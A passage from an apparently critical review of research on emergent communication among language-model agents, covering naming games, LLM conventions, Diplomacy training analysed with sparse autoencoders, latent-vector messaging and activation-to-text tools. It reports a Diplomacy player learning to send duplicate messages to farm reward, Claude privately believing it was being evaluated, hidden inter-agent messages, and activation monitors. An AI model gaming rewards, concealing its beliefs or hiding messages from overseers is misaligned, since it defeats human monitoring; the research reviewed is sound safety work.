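Pairs of people improved from 52 percent success in the first round to 80 percent in the fourth. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round but did not improve after that, and mixed pairs reached 66 percent. All these figures are well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. For all three kinds of pairs, languages with higher topographic similarity led to more success, which fits the earlier finding that compositional structure helps when learners have few examples.

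The models' labels were longer and more repetitive than people's. Only 62 percent of the models' labels were unique, compared with 84 percent of people's. A duplicate label can still work because it only has to distinguish the target from three distractors. People also took shortcuts, such as labeling two green shapes "pufepufe." Using repetition to show number would become unwieldy for large numbers.

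Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the differences to the learning biases of people and language models. The experiment doesn't isolate those biases, because people had to remember the labels, while the model could consult a list of them at every turn. The model also received each image as a list of attributes, such as "orange" for the color, so the image was already divided into the parts a compositional language needs.

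The mixed pairs' languages were more like people's than like the models'. The researchers infer from this that the model is the more flexible partner. Scoring the person's and the model's labels separately would show more directly which partner adapted.

A vocabulary stored in a prompt is unusually easy to study because researchers can read and edit every entry. But reading the entries doesn't show what rule the model uses to name an image that isn't listed. Researchers could test a proposed rule by changing the label of one green shape and checking whether the model's names for new green shapes also change.

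*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) tests whether agents can invent a way to express numbers from scratch, so it excludes models pretrained on human language. A speaker sees shapes arranged in rows, columns or grids and sends up to eight characters, chosen from A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and *. A listener then picks the matching image out of four. Later phases introduce new shapes and larger numbers.

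| Test accuracy | All questions | New shape | New number | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs of people | 87% | 84% | 73% | 69% |
| Convolutional autoencoder, all parts trained | 72% | 56% | 69% | 38% |
| Convolutional autoencoder, frozen | 66% | 58% | 38% | 62% |
| Vision-language transformer | 65% | 47% | 50% | 31% |

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed form was a message of eight symbols, so the networks were playing a reconstruction game. A second network then chose the candidate most similar to the reconstruction.

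People did better overall, but the last column is less informative than it looks. All its scores are multiples of 1/13, which suggests it covers only 13 questions. If so, people and the frozen autoencoder differ by one answer there. People also already knew arithmetic, and Cooper and Cooper chose the characters partly to help them.

The codes people invented were easy to interpret because the participants handed in their notebooks. Most pairs' codes reserved particular positions in the message for the shape and the numbers of rows and columns, much like a language with high positional disentanglement. One pair rediscovered the base-three numbers that the program used to generate the images. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test directly for compositional structure, so a network's accuracy doesn't show whether its code expresses numbers or some other property that distinguishes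 the candidates.

### Conventions in populations of models

Agents can also agree on a name that refers to nothing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli placed copies of one language model in populations of 24. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five games but did not mention a wider population.

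Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter, as did larger populations of up to 200 agents. They settled on some letters much more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable, like the signals in Lewis's game, and each should have been equally likely.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M and recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to particular histories. Without any history, it chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After two games, its choices were no longer symmetric:

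| First game | Second game | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 84.8% |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45.1% |

The second row swaps the letters in the first, so an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both rows. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the model chose M 56.3 percent of the time. Small preferences for M make M more common in later histories, and populations usually settled on M.

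The histories in the table come from tests of individual agents, which show that each agent is biased once it has played two games. Ashery and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a collective bias can emerge even when individual agents are unbiased. Interaction amplifies the individual bias, but testing an agent with an empty memory misses it. Researchers interpreting an agent should therefore sample its choices across the histories it is likely to encounter.

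The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The number depended on the model and the letter, ranging from one agent in a population of 48 in the easiest case for Llama 3 70B to 67 percent of the population in the hardest case for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M without any such agents.

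### Changes during Diplomacy training

Those models learned between games only through their prompts. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, including its negotiations, and looked for changes in its behavior over 25 training steps.

The researchers used two methods to find what changed over training. In the first, they ran the game transcripts through another language model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into features, each of which tended to respond to a particular kind of text. They selected features that became more or less active over training and had a language model group similar ones. In the second, language models summarized each game and each batch of games, then proposed hypotheses about what had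 changed.

The features came from Gemma's activations, not the trained player's. A feature for imperial language can therefore show that the player used such language increasingly often, but not how the player represented its opponents or its plans.

Grouped features picked up local habits, such as adopting a Napoleonic persona, issuing ultimatums and correcting mistakes in mid-thought. Summaries picked up broader changes, including coordinated alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with the game's tools. The researchers then tested whether these explanations were useful:

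| Source of hypothesis | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it easy to apply | Helped language-model judges | Helped people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts were three developers of the training environment. For the last two columns, judges were asked which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis such as "imperial role-play increases." The column for language-model judges counts only significant improvements, while the column for people counts any improvement.

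Experts liked the summaries best, but the summaries tended to mislead people. People were right 48 percent of the time without a hypothesis, compared with an average across hypotheses of 57 percent for grouped features and 32 percent for summaries. Yan and colleagues suggest that behavior spanning a whole game is hard to recognize in a short excerpt. The results for particular hypotheses are very uncertain because the 277 answers were divided among 18 hypotheses, with and without help, which leaves about eight answers for each score.

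The choice of excerpts also made the task easier. The researchers took the excerpt for the predicted stage from passages where the behavior occurred, and chose the other excerpt at random. Someone who was told that imperial role-play increases during training could answer correctly by picking the excerpt with an emperor, even if emperors were equally common early in training. When the researchers chose both excerpts at random for language-model judges, the average gain from features fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 points, so this selection doesn't explain the whole effect. Both averages are far below the gains of 44 to 53 points that the paper highlights for its best grouped features.

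As a more practical test, the researchers added ten of the hypotheses to the prompt of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report t = 2.91 and p = 0.006, but describe only ten games in each condition. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, t = 2.91 would require 20 games in each condition. With ten, t would be about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The test also lacked a control prompt with ten generic tips, which would have shown whether these particular hypotheses mattered.

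The best-supported finding is that the player began sending duplicate messages during training, which rewarded it with 0.02 points for each message during movement phases, whether or not anyone used the message. Features also revealed duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. The researchers had not thought to look for duplication before the features revealed it. Simple text matching, which does not rely on Gemma's activations, confirmed that both kinds of duplication became more common late in training.

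### Messages made of activations

Some systems let language models exchange internal vectors without turning them into words. A sender may pass on its hidden states or its key-value cache, the stored vectors a model uses to refer back to earlier text. The aim is to preserve information that the sender would lose by choosing one word at a time.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* tested a system of this kind with two sizes of the language model Qwen3. Comparing the real message, no message and a message about another question divides the overall effect into two parts:

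(real − none) = (other question − none) + (real − other question).

The first part on the right is what the receiver gains from getting any message of this kind. The second is what it gains because the message concerns the right question. In percentage points of accuracy:

| Test and model size | Overall effect | Any message | Right question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math, 4 billion parameters | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
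| School math, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Science questions, 4 billion | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| Science questions, 8 billion | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Competition math, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition math, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

Overall accuracy would be misleading in the first and last rows. In the first row, the smaller model used the content of the messages, but the benefit almost canceled the harm from receiving any message, so accuracy barely changed. In the last row, messages about unrelated questions produced most of the large gain in accuracy.

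On competition math, the larger model also scored 10.0 points higher with the sender's message than with either its own message or no message, so its own message did not improve its score. A message from the sender about the wrong question still raised the score by 8.1 points. Most of the second agent's apparent benefit therefore did not come from information about the question. These estimates come from one run with 40 questions, and the 95 percent interval for the sender's advantage over the larger model's own message runs from 2.5 to 20 points.

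Measuring only the receiver's next word would miss some of these effects. The messages improved accuracy on competition math even in runs where they barely changed the first word of the answer. These models reason at length before answering, so a message may affect them only later, as it may for a game-playing agent with memory.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* describes a task that the agents can't solve without using each other's messages. One agent must tell the other which slot it needs a code from, and the other, which has the codes, must send back the right one. The 1,024 examples form matched pairs with separate private information. The study compares agents that communicate throughout their work with agents that exchange messages only once, just before the receiver answers.

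### Translating activations into text

Swapping messages shows whether the receiver uses them, but not what they contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for turning a model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

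In one example from Anthropic, the description showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Descriptions also revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported such findings with other methods and found that the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested.

The method is also a reconstruction game, with the description as the message. As with the Facebook chatbots, fluent English doesn't guarantee that the two copies use words in their ordinary senses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. One test would be to paraphrase a description before reconstruction. If the reconstructing copy could still recover the activation, the information would lie in the description's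 meaning rather than its exact wording.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that lists concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It translates activations into words with a linear map built from the average effect of activations on the model's later computation. Their new version groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and largely discards groups that give poor results. It identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

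Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models already use tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, this approach is proving more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Using such tools on messages between agents would require further checks. The autoencoder learns to translate one model's residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer. A hidden state sent between two copies of that model might be suitable input, but a key-value cache is a different kind of data and would probably need its own translator. Even a perfect translation would show only what the message contains, not whether that content helps the receiving agent. For the larger Qwen3 model on competition math, a translation might reveal a detailed solution to the question, but messages about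 other questions helped almost as much.
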